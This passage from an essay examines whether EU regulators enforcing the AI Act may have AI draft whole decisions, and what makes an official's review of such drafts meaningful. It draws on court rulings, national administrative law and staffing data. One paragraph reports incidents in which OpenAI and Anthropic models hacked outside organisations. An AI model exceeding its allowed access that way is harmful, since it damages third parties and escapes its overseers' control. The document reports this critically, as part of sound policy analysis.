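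Usually, though, nobody will ask how a decision was prepared, because EU acts are presumed lawful. The PVC companies saw internal documents only because the court found their evidence of irregularities "serious and convincing". With an AI draft, a citation of a judgment that doesn't exist could serve as evidence, as the odd typography did in that case. A court might then ask for the logs, the successive versions and a record of when the official opened each version.

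### Calculated amounts and opaque systems

The Landesbank case also clarifies what reasons an authority must give when a calculation produces the result. The SRB calculates banks' yearly contributions to a fund for failing banks with a formula that compares each bank with the others. The study *10 years of Banking Union case law* (2024) calls these contributions the most contentious area of litigation on bank resolution. The lower court had wanted every bank to be able to verify its own amount, which would have meant revealing competitors' confidential data.

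The Court of Justice of the European Union required less. The SRB must give a bank the method of calculation and enough information to understand in essence how the SRB took the bank's situation into account. The SRB still lost, because it had withheld the limits of the "bins" into which it sorts banks by risk, although it could have published them without revealing any bank's confidential data. If somebody challenges the figures, the EU courts can also demand the underlying data.

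So a company can't insist on being able to reproduce every calculation behind an order. But this relaxed standard depends on there being a method to disclose. If a language model proposes a fine of €2 million, there is no formula behind the figure. The official would have to derive the amount step by step from published guidelines and set out those steps in the reasons.

Azzutti and Batista, in *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision*, start from the same duty, which they see as the basis for understanding, contesting and reviewing the ECB's decisions. They propose sorting a supervisor's AI systems by scope of application, type of data, autonomy and opacity. Systems that only collect or organise data would face light rules. Opaque or autonomous systems, and some that make recommendations to staff, would need impact assessments, transparency and a human in the loop. The ECB could not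 use systems that their users can't meaningfully understand or control. A drafting model could be allowed with those safeguards or banned, depending on whether "understand" refers to how the model works or to the draft. The second reading is more practical and fits what courts check.

The Court of Justice has occasionally required human review directly. Marchetti cites *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on surveillance in France, under which a person must individually re-examine any positive result from automated analysis before the authorities take a measure against somebody. This supports having a machine prepare a decision and a human review it, but re-examining a case involves more than approving a text about it. The ruling concerned the mass analysis of people's communications data, so it is uncertain whether it applies to an order against a company.

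### National rules

Mir (2024), in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, notes that the Act doesn't settle what legal basis an automated decision needs, whether AI may help with discretionary decisions, or how to give reasons when a system is opaque. The legislature could have answered these questions for the EU's own administration under Article 298 TFEU, but it didn't. Even if it had, most authorities that enforce EU law would still follow national procedure.

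Mir also argues that the Act is a "regulatory shield" that stops member states from placing extra burdens on the development of ordinary AI systems. This argument probably does not apply to national procedural law, because that law governs how a state's own officials reach decisions rather than how AI systems are developed.

Finland's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions that no human checks and approves, so they don't apply when an official reviews and adopts an AI draft. The general duties to investigate the case and give reasons apply instead. Since May 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. In the second situation, the official's judgement comes before the automated step, whereas with an AI draft it comes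 afterwards. The automated processing must follow rules that people drew up in advance, which in practice excludes language models.

In France, the Constitutional Council's decision of 12 June 2018 also concerns individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. The Council accepted them subject to safeguards, but required the authority to master the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it processed their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation can't be the sole basis of a decision. A commercial language model doesn't revise its own rules between cases, but few authorities could explain in detail how it works. Having an official adopt the decision avoids this problem, as long as the official's contribution is real.

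Another French rule does apply to decisions that a human adopts. Under the code on relations between the public and the administration, an individual decision based on algorithmic processing must include a notice informing the addressee of this. On request, the authority must explain how far and in what way the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and which parameters it applied. The rule was written with scoring and allocation systems in mind, and it is hard to say what the "parameters" of an AI-drafted order would be. Some regulators could also invoke exceptions, such as the one that protects the investigation of offences.

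Italy regulates human-adopted decisions most directly. Article 14 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, lets public administrations use AI in a supporting role, with respect for the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who alone remains responsible. They must also ensure that people can find out how the AI works and trace its use. Whether a complete draft still counts as support is debatable. The next article, on courts, is much stricter and reserves to the judge every decision on the interpretation of the law and the assessment of facts and evidence. The legislature could have reserved the individual steps to a human in Article 14 too, but it did so only for judges.

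The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, had developed its own principles before that, in disputes about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools and sent some of them to distant provinces for no apparent reason. In a judgment of December 2019, the court required that people be able to learn how the algorithm works, that it not discriminate, and that it not be the only basis of the decision. The last principle requires a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automatic result. The court saw no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions. An AI draft with a competent reviewer would therefore probably pass, although "capable of" leaves open whether the reviewer has to use that capability.

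In Germany, by contrast, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The order in the recruitment case involves a choice between several measures, so a German authority couldn't automate it fully. By its wording, section 35a doesn't apply when an official decides on the basis of a draft.

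Older provisions of the same Act, which date from the time of computer-printed mass notices, relax the rules for decisions issued "with the help of" automatic equipment. Such a decision doesn't need a signature, or even reasons if the circumstances don't call for them. A regulator couldn't use these provisions to leave the reasons out of an AI-drafted order against a provider, because EU market surveillance law requires the order to state its exact grounds.

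Section 35a doesn't specify how much an official has to do before a decision stops being entirely automatic. If she signs a discretionary order without reading it, the company could argue that the section applies and that the order violates it. It could also argue, on a much older ground, that the authority didn't exercise its discretion at all. German courts annul discretionary decisions for that reason, even if the authority could lawfully have chosen the same result.

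## What is the case for letting AI prepare the whole decision?

The case for full preparation is that the law leaves room for it and that authorities can't do their work properly without it. It has five premises:

1. No rule in the AI Act forbids an authority to have AI prepare a whole decision.
2. The law attaches responsibility to adoption, so the authority answers for the decision regardless of who or what drafted it.
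3. A meaningful human review before adoption keeps the judgement human.
4. Supervisors are qualified to carry out such a review.
5. Without AI, enforcement of the Act will fall short.

The first four premises concern whether full preparation is permissible, and the fifth gives a reason to want it. An authority with plenty of staff could accept the first four and still write its own orders. The fifth does not expand the legal powers of an authority that is short of staff.

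Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole. Several authors support one or two of its premises, but citing them for the conclusion would be wrong.

### Micklitz and Sartor's proposal

The closest published argument is a 2024 article by Micklitz and Sartor, who want the Act's enforcers to use AI because there are many of them and they have a lot to read. At EU level, the Commission alone supervises *general-purpose AI models*, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, through its AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to risks. An AI Board with one member per country coordinates the national authorities, and an Advisory Forum represents interested groups. Besides the EDPS, other EU agencies oversee fields such as finance and energy.

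Each member state must also designate at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems, making at least 54 authorities across the EU. Micklitz and Sartor think there could be many more, since the EU's existing list of market surveillance authorities for all products has over 1,000 entries. Outside certifiers have almost no role for software like the recruitment tool, because its provider certifies it, so the market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to check whether the documentation is true.

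Micklitz and Sartor suspect this design owes more to "wishful thinking" than to experience. They describe national authorities as understaffed, often short of expertise and very unequally funded. They admit little empirical evidence exists, and some of what they cite dates from the early 1990s. In their view, AI could make up for part of the shortage and narrow the gap between strong and weak authorities, if all of them get the tools. The Act doesn't address this possibility.

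They see five fields in which AI could help:

| Field | What AI would do | In the recruitment case |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI systems | Measure accuracy and fairness across groups | Compare the rankings of applicants over and under 55 |
| Documentation | Help firms write it and authorities extract information from it | Find every passage about the training data |
| Communication | Manage workflows, draft questions and replies, generate explanations | Draft a request for the missing logs |
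| Legal assessment | Compare the facts with the legal requirements, using formal rules and past cases | Propose whether the training data fall short |
| Violations committed through AI | Detect, for example, output that copies protected works | Probably nothing |

These fields cover much of the work from detection to applying the law, but not choosing the measure or writing the reasons. Micklitz and Sartor mention that language models can draft court documents, but their conclusion describes AI as support for human experts. They also don't think every question in the table has a technical answer. Different fairness metrics can give incompatible results for the same software, so somebody has to decide which matters.

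Micklitz and Sartor's main example is Claudette, a system they helped to develop, which searches consumer contracts and privacy policies for unfair clauses. It learned from clauses that legal experts had labelled fair, potentially unfair or unfair, and they report that it successfully classifies clauses in new documents. They acknowledge that it can assess whether a clause is lawful, but not whether the company complies with it. They also note that Claudette works on texts that companies publish, whereas an AI system's technical documentation is confidential and may omit whatever its provider would rather not discuss.

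A similar tool could detect that the company in the recruitment case never states the age distribution of its training data. If the company stated a false distribution, the tool would probably miss it. Labelling a clause is also a much smaller task than preparing an order, which requires addressing the company's objections and choosing between a correction and a recall.

Language models have improved, as Micklitz and Sartor expected when they called for careful human control in 2024. One could now argue that this control can be lighter, and their article contains no direct answer to that argument. But catching errors is only one reason for a human to check a draft. The official also has to make the decision her own, however accurate the model is.

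### What the law allows

The premise that the Act contains no ban is correct, although the Act can be read in more than one way. Mir adds that the Act has no chapter on public authorities, even though many of its provisions apply to them.

However, the lack of a ban means less for an authority than for a company, which may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. An authority needs a legal basis for what it does to others. And if Micklitz and Sartor are right that the legislature thought of AI only as something to regulate, the lack of a ban isn't a decision in favour of AI drafting.

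A defender of full preparation can reply that the authority already has its legal basis, because Article 79 lets it order a correction and officials have never needed separate statutory permission to type such orders on a word processor. This argument works well as long as the draft is an internal document with no effects of its own. But under the SCHUFA judgment, a draft that determines the outcome for a natural person can itself be the decision, and then a general power to issue orders isn't enough, so the argument is safer in the company's case than in the tenant's.

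The case law on prepared decisions also gives good support to the premise about responsibility, because the body that adopts an act has to defend it in court. But identifying who is responsible for a mistake doesn't establish how likely one is. If the authority wrongly orders the company to rebuild software that works, a court may annul the order two years later, when the company has already paid for the work. The same cases show that an authority can't treat the preparation as legally irrelevant just because it takes responsibility at the end.

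### Whether review keeps the judgement human

This argument risks being circular. If a meaningful review *means* one that keeps the judgement human, the premise is true by definition, and the argument then depends on whether officials carry out such reviews. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that this is hard to prove from the outside. An authority could still produce useful evidence, such as the drafts its officials rejected or rewrote.

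*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, distinguishes a human who is part of the decision process from one who is systematically prepared to monitor it and intervene. It argues that the prepared overseer may protect people better. An official who signs AI drafts is part of the process, since no order goes out without her signature. But if she first sees the case when the draft arrives and has had no training in how the model fails, she isn't an overseer in this sense.

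I think the more serious objection concerns what happens during writing.

Officials sometimes change their minds while drafting because the reasons they had planned to give don't hold together once written down. Someone who reads finished, fluent reasons is less likely to notice this. The law accepts that risk when ministers and boards adopt other people's drafts, but a human case handler wrote those drafts and could point out problems. When AI prepares the whole decision, no human has tested the reasons by trying to write them.

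The defender's best answer is that officials can also test an argument without writing it themselves. They can look for the weakest finding, try to write the opposite order in a few lines, or ask a colleague to argue the company's side. These methods take time and discipline, so the answer holds for officials who have both.

### Whether supervisors are qualified

In *AI and the Future of Supervision*, Vasse, Hiemstra and colleagues (2025) argue most clearly that supervisors are well suited to this work. They point out that much of supervision consists of drafting, analysing and quality-checking text, which generative AI does well. Regulators also learn to evaluate text critically, spot inconsistencies and establish the facts behind an assertion, skills that Vasse and colleagues consider invaluable for dealing with AI's biases and fabrications.

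All four authors work or have worked for Promontory, an IBM-owned consultancy that advises financial institutions on regulation. Vasse is a director there and previously spent 11 years as chief operations officer of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, so he knows the work firsthand. But IBM could profit if supervisors buy more AI, and the article recommends that supervisors collaborate with the private sector. The claim about supervisors' skills is based on experience and plausibility, not on a test of how many errors supervisors find. The article describes AI that assists supervisors by drafting documents, gathering data and giving feedback, and doesn't argue that AI should prepare the whole decision.

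The skill also may not transfer completely. A supervisor reads a bank's letter with suspicion because she knows the bank wants something. She has no such obvious reason to suspect a draft from her own authority's software, but Vasse and colleagues themselves warn that AI-generated text can seem credible when it is wrong.

Training in reading text is also of limited use for checking technical facts. In the recruitment case, a good lawyer can check whether the draft quotes the documentation correctly, but it takes a statistician to judge whether the training data represent older applicants well enough. Here two premises of the argument for full preparation nearly contradict each other, since one is that reviewers are qualified and the other is that experts are scarce. They are compatible only if AI frees the few experts from routine work so that they can review the difficult findings.

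Figures on financial authorities worldwide suggest that many aren't ready. Resch's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* cites the State of SupTech Report 2025, a survey of the technology that supervisors use. Of the agencies surveyed, 67% were using, piloting or exploring AI, while 37% had no formal governance or ethical framework for it. Only 12% required training in ethical AI principles. The 12% is at best an indirect sign of how well officials would review AI drafts, because such training isn't the same as practice in checking them.

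Letting AI prepare whole decisions could also cause a longer-term problem, because today's supervisors learned to judge decisions by writing them. If AI writes them all from 2028 on, an official who joins that year may have to review drafts in 2035 without ever having written a decision herself. An authority could deal with this by having new staff write some decisions unaided, though it would then save less time than it hoped.

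### The shortage of staff

The AI Office is the best-documented example of the shortage. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had given a slightly higher count in a parliamentary reply before then. She said the AI safety unit had over 40 staff and the whole Office more than 140, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

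The Office is growing slowly. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. That November, the Office wanted another 53 people to handle more centralised enforcement, according to Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025). The Commission announced 38 additional staff in July 2026 (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 people by 2030, up from 36, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

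The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than thirty providers received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, received additional questions.

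OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about incidents in which their models hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the two companies had volunteered documents but the Office found them insufficient. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission wanted further details. The companies' answers could become the evidence for a fine or an order, though the requests themselves are neither.

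If thirty providers each sent 500 pages, the evaluation unit would have 15,000 pages to read, or about 400 per person. People can read that much, but checking whether it is true takes much longer. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories say that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. AI could help with some of that verification, but a tool that drafts decisions from the providers' own documents wouldn't.

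Some of the obstacles to enforcement have little to do with paperwork. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation that lists staffing and budgets among the obstacles, but also fears about competitiveness and the delay of the high-risk rules. It also found that OpenAI's incident fell into a legal grey area, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. At national level, only eight member states had notified their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 (2026) cites in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark still had no designated national supervisor in August, so there was no authority for which AI could draft orders.

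The shortage is also a stronger reason to let AI help with preparation than to let it prepare the whole decision. Suppose an order takes 200 hours of staff time: 100 to read the file, 60 to test the software and hear the company, and 40 to write. Search and extraction tools that halve the reading time save 50 hours. Having AI write the order too saves another 40, but if a meaningful review of the draft takes 25 hours, the net saving is only 15. With a one-hour review, it would be 39. Shortening the review therefore strengthens the capacity argument, but it also makes it harder to claim that the judgement stays human.

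At fifteen hours saved per order, an authority that issues 100 orders a year would still gain 1,500 hours, nearly a full-time official's working year. For a badly understaffed authority, the realistic alternative to an AI-drafted order may be a hasty human one, or none. If no order is issued, the older applicants whom the software pushes down the list would get no help. This is the strongest argument for full preparation, and it applies most clearly where the authority would use the time it saves to open more cases.

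### What the draft leaves out

An official who reviews a draft tends to check what is in it. Suppose the draft order in the recruitment case concentrates on the three weeks of missing logs. She opens the logs, confirms the gap and signs. The draft has only one sentence on the complaints, which were about older applicants, and she may never ask why it says so little about them.

A human case handler's draft can be just as one-sided as an AI's, and the hearing offers some protection against both. If the authority's provisional view omits an email that clears the company, the company will point this out. But it won't point out an omission that works in its favour, and the rejected applicants usually aren't at the hearing to do so. An official could reduce the problem by reading the complaints and the company's reply before she opens the draft.

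### When discretion becomes a pattern

Suppose an authority issues 200 correction orders in a year, and its model proposes a three-month deadline in 190 of them. The officials who review the drafts don't change the deadline, because three months is defensible in each case. By the end of the year, the authority has a policy on deadlines that nobody adopted. If an update to the model then shortens the usual proposal to two months, the policy changes, again without anyone deciding that it should.

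Consistency is partly a good thing, since companies in the same position should get the same deadline, and human officials can be arbitrary. But an authority with discretion has to consider the individual case, and a small firm may need longer than a large one. The pattern could also reinforce itself. Micklitz and Sartor suggest merging different authorities' past cases into large datasets for AI to learn from. If AI drafted many of those cases, the next model would learn partly from the previous model's drafts, and the same pattern could spread through several countries.

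Software makes this easier to control in one respect. An authority can count the deadlines its model proposes and run old files through each new version to see what changes, which it can't do with its staff. It can also publish its own guidelines on deadlines and have the model apply them. Officials would then have chosen the general policy, though they would still need to notice when a firm deserves an exception.

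### Models made by supervised firms

Micklitz and Sartor warn that authorities shouldn't become dependent on "their regulators" (evidently a slip for the firms they regulate) for technology. This risk is especially high for the AI Office, because it supervises the companies whose models it would most likely want to use.

If the Commission used an OpenAI model on OpenAI's servers to draft a decision about an incident at OpenAI, it would be sending confidential evidence to the company under investigation. Even with strict contractual protection, few outsiders would trust the result. The Commission can also cut off a company's access to the EU market. If its own staff relied on that company's model, this measure could deprive them of the tool they use to prepare decisions, which would give them a self-interested reason to choose a milder measure.

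The dependence can extend to the concepts in the draft. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office enforces rules whose central ideas, such as frontier safety, still depend partly on providers' own criteria and know-how. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these were choices. A model that learned from the industry's documents could treat the usual tests as adequate simply because they are usual, and an official who shared that assumption would see nothing to correct.

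An authority can run a model with openly available weights on its own servers, which keeps the evidence in-house and means no outsider can switch the model off. It can also compare drafts from two unrelated providers. Neither precaution removes assumptions shared across the industry, and running a model in-house requires technical staff, whom authorities struggle to hire. Micklitz and Sartor want public institutions to help develop enforcement tools and make them widely available. For a small national authority, a shared public tool may be the only realistic way to avoid depending on a firm it supervises.

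## What makes a human review meaningful?

No EU law defines a meaningful review. The closest official texts come from data protection authorities, because data protection law treats a decision about a person as solely automated if the human's part is only a formality.

The European guidelines on automated decisions, which date from 2017 and were revised in February 2018, require human review to be more than "just a token gesture" (quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a 2025 consultation text from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), their main condition is that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. No newer text from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, seems to have replaced this passage. More detailed guidance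 comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and from national authorities such as the Dutch one, which published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if it actively improves the quality of decisions. This definition works for a system as a whole but badly for a single case, where the practical criteria are more useful. An official may, for example, study a correct draft for three days and find nothing to improve.

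### Authority, competence, evidence and time

An official has real authority to change a result only if she won't suffer for using it. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisers at the employment offices were formally allowed to correct its results but rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, and a trainer warned them that they would have to explain themselves to the ministry.

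A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the tool. The Dutch text suggests asking whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm and whether she knows how often the algorithm makes mistakes. If no one person knows enough, a team can do the review. In the recruitment case, a lawyer and a statistician could share the work, but somebody would still have to judge whether the two parts fit together.

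The reviewer also needs access to more than the system's output. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reads the European guidelines as requiring the reviewer to consider all the data relevant to the decision, which can include information the system never processed. For example, an algorithm may flag an empty address field as suspicious when it is empty because the person's address is protected, and a phone call may be the only way to find out. If the reviewer cannot consider such information, the decision may still count as solely automated.

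None of these texts specifies how many minutes a review should take. The Dutch authority thinks it depends on the context, and warns against daily targets. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift and a rule that reviewers do no other work while reviewing. Targets can undermine reviews, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices from 2016 to 2019. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management prioritised volume.

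The official also has to examine the individual case. For systems that make a very high volume of decisions, the EDPS accepts that humans may review only a sample, although they then find errors after the harm has occurred. Sampling doesn't suit orders that an official must adopt one by one. A sample can show how well officials review orders, but they still have to review the orders outside it.

These criteria aren't binding, and the EDPS says its checklist isn't a formal compliance test. They also concern decisions about individuals, so the company in the recruitment case couldn't invoke them directly. But a court deciding whether the official exercised her discretion over the company would probably ask much the same questions.

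### What Uber's reviewers did

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied several of these criteria to Uber. Four drivers had lost their accounts because the company suspected them of fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software with dozens of rules had flagged them, and two employees of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, these employees had to analyse facts besides the software's output to confirm or rule out fraud. Their decision had to be unanimous, according to the summary of the first judgment in the case in WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

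On paper, Uber's review resembles what a careful regulator might set up. The lower court had accepted it as human involvement, but the Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers because Uber hadn't shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber hadn't explained how the two employees had influenced the decisions. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, the court also found their qualifications and knowledge unclear. Nobody had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

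The fourth driver had a personal interview before losing his account, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had been involved in his case. An interview can give the reviewers information that the software lacks, and the driver can confirm that it happened, though it doesn't prove that anybody listened.

Uber couldn't show that the Kraków employees had examined all four cases carefully. They may have done so, and the court didn't find that they had done nothing. Uber later maintained that its review was meaningful and that the ruling concerned only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

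A regulator has to hear the company before it issues an order, but this does not always put the regulator in the fourth driver's situation. If AI summarises the company's reply and drafts the answer to it, the hearing is no evidence that the official considered anything the company said.

Uber's later fine is less useful for judging how much review is enough, because the company and the regulator disagree about whether a human took part at all. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding a "complete absence of human intervention" in some deactivations. These included temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings. Uber replied that humans had reviewed every permanent deactivation, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*,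 and it plans to appeal.

### Reviewing the draft and reviewing the case

Someone who reviews a draft reads the text and perhaps the sources it cites. She can notice that the deadline in the reasons differs from the one in the order, that a cited judgment doesn't exist, or that a log covers fewer weeks than the draft claims. To review the case, she would have to open the file and ask what the decision should be.

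Suppose the company supplied the logs for the three missing weeks in an annex to its reply, under a misleading file name, and the AI system overlooked them. The draft states that the logs in folder 12 have a three-week gap. The official opens the folder and finds the gap. The statement and its citation are correct, but the order is wrong. She would have found the mistake only by reading the company's reply with its annexes.

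The reviewer needs a way to find documents in the file without the tool that prepared the draft, such as a plain list of all the documents. If she opens the file but searches it with the same tool, it may again miss an annex that it missed when preparing the draft.

But a file can contain 3,000 documents, and the official can't read them all. The Dutch guidance suggests that reviewers also see some randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did *not* select. She could similarly open random documents that the draft doesn't cite. This is a good check on the search tool over many cases, but a poor way to find evidence that clears one company. If one document out of 3,000 clears the company, a random sample of 100 has about a 3% chance of including it. Even with five such documents, the chance of finding at least one is only about 16%. She would do better to read what the people involved wrote,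 in this case the complaints and the company's whole reply.

An official who has reviewed the case still needs to review the draft. If she knows the file well, she may read the draft too quickly because she already agrees with it, and miss an invented citation.

It also matters when the human gets involved. In its October 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that authorities may use automated risk selection in supervision without a specific law. According to a government answer published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the selection may be used only to decide whether to make enquiries or collect information. Any consequences for the person must wait for a meaningful human review, and further conditions apply. In that model, a human investigates after the automated selection, whereas if AI prepares the whole decision, the investigation is already over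 when the human receives the draft.

According to the Dutch consultation text, human intervention is less meaningful if a person checks only the algorithm's output, especially when it isn't clear how the algorithm arrived at it, because the decision has essentially already been made. The text adds that a thorough human analysis before the final decision can still be meaningful. This is about as close as any official guidance comes to answering whether AI may prepare the whole decision, though the answer depends on what "thorough" means.

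### Three reviews of the same order

The official in the recruitment case receives the draft order with its 60 statements. Assume that she is competent, that she may reject or rewrite the draft, and that she can open the whole file. She could review it in three ways:

| | Ten-minute sign-off | Check of every statement | Provisional view first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she does | Reads the draft and signs | Compares all 60 statements with their sources | Reads the main documents, writes down her own view, then checks the draft |
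| Time | 10 seconds per statement | About 4 hours, at 4 minutes per statement | Perhaps 25 hours |
| What she can find | Contradictions, odd wording | Also false statements and bad citations | Also omissions and a badly chosen measure |
| Is it meaningful? | No | Doubtful | Yes |

The ten-minute sign-off is not a meaningful review, even though she has the authority and competence to change the result, because she hasn't had time to examine anything. But if she led the investigation and heard the company, she may already know the case well enough to see in ten minutes whether the draft is right. The same applies to a director who signs after a case handler has reviewed the file. In both situations, the ten minutes come at the end of a much longer review. Ten minutes are not enough for an official who first sees the case when the draft arrives.

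A court would probably find that checking every statement is more than symbolic, but the official would be reviewing only the draft. She would miss the annex with the logs, and checking the 60 statements wouldn't lead her to consider whether three months is a fair deadline. The review becomes meaningful if she also reads the company's reply and the complaints and decides on the measure and the deadline herself. Otherwise, she hasn't considered all the relevant data, which the European guidelines require for decisions about people.

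A review is clearly meaningful when the official forms a provisional view first. She reads the complaints, the company's reply and the main technical evidence before she sees the draft. She writes half a page on whether there is a breach, what the authority should order and how long the company should get. Then she opens the draft, looks into every difference from her own view and checks the statements against their sources. For tasks that aren't urgent, the EDPS similarly suggests that reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's, which makes automation bias easier to detect. The Dutch guidance describes the same technique as a test of whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgement.

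The authority needs a provisional view for the hearing anyway, so the official could write hers then. But it must be her own view. If she bases it on an AI summary of the file, she may only repeat the draft's mistakes in her own words.

The line between the second and third reviews is unclear. No court seems to have decided how much of a large file an official must read in the original, or whether she may form her view after glancing at the draft. A simple case about one missing document may need no separate provisional view. Checking the statements can achieve less as the order depends more on discretion.

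A second reviewer can help but doesn't replace any of this. The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects. Uber required two employees to agree, and it made no difference in court. A second official's approval adds little if both officials spend only ten minutes on the draft.

### How an authority could prove the review

In the Uber case, Uber had to make it plausible that humans had been involved. The single programmer could try to make the authority do the same if data protection law covers her order, but the company can't. It would normally have to show signs of an irregularity first, as the PVC producers did. An authority should keep good records for both orders, because it can't know in advance which one somebody will challenge.

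The most convincing record would be the official's provisional view, saved with a timestamp before the system released the draft. A log of the documents she opened would also be useful, especially if it includes documents the draft doesn't cite. She could add a short note on the company's main objections and her reasons for choosing the measure. In light of the Uber case, the record would also include her qualifications and how many other files she reviewed that day.

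None of these records proves that the official thought about the case. A log shows only that a document was on her screen, and she could copy a provisional view from an earlier case. But a view she writes before seeing the draft may differ from it, which makes such views harder to fake over time. If the two differed in 15 out of 100 cases, and the final order sometimes followed her view and sometimes the draft, with a sentence explaining why, it would be difficult to call those reviews symbolic.

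The number of drafts that officials change is weak evidence for or against meaningful review. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether the officers judged independently.

As with the benefits office's repayment orders, the correction rate doesn't show how many of the wrong drafts the officials caught. If they correct 10 out of 200 AI-drafted orders, they may have found every serious error or missed another 40. To find out, a second official has to examine some of the files without seeing the draft. The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample as an example, which would be 20 files here. At 25 hours each, they would take 500 hours, a sixth of the 3,000 hours that AI drafting would save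 at 15 hours per order.

A high rate of changes isn't necessarily a good sign either. The EDPS writes that a system which needs frequent human correction shouldn't be in use until someone fixes it. If managers treat the rate as a target, officials can also meet it by moving deadlines by a week. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore recommends using the rate only as a starting point for further investigation.

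Planted errors give more direct evidence, and the authority could also use them to test oversight under Article 14. Both the EDPS and the Dutch authority suggest them. Such a test gives some evidence of how attentive the official is in general, but it can't show whether she was paying attention on the day she signed the order against the company.

Collecting evidence about a review can also damage it. The EDPS checklist sensibly recommends recording and analysing every override, but the Polish advisers stopped correcting the algorithm partly because all their corrections were recorded. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the system. An authority could reduce this effect by recording acceptances as thoroughly as changes and asking for reasons in both cases.

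### "Human in the loop" as a label

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes AI systems sound safer than they are. The phrase fits control engineering, where a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine, but a decision about a company or a job seeker has no such return path. It suggests control without explaining who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A good example is Uber's attempt to rely on a human in the loop in its defence, which Eurofound notes the court rejected.

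McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, somewhat overstates the problem in complaining that nobody specifies who this human is or how to enforce the role. The EDPS had published its checklist six months earlier. The law firm DLA Piper sees the checklist as a way to turn legal concepts into a process that an organisation can carry out, document and improve. Wilson and colleagues' questions are close to the authorities' criteria. If an auditor can answer those questions for a particular regulator, human review there is more than nominal.

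This is a good reply, but its strength depends on what the auditor checks. Many items on the checklist concern the conditions for a review, such as training, a written task description and an easily reached override button. These items have the same weakness as a checklist audit under Article 14. A few items test the reviewers themselves, through planted errors, periodic decisions made without the system, and the rate at which independent reviewers disagree. An auditor who has time for only part of the list should start with those.

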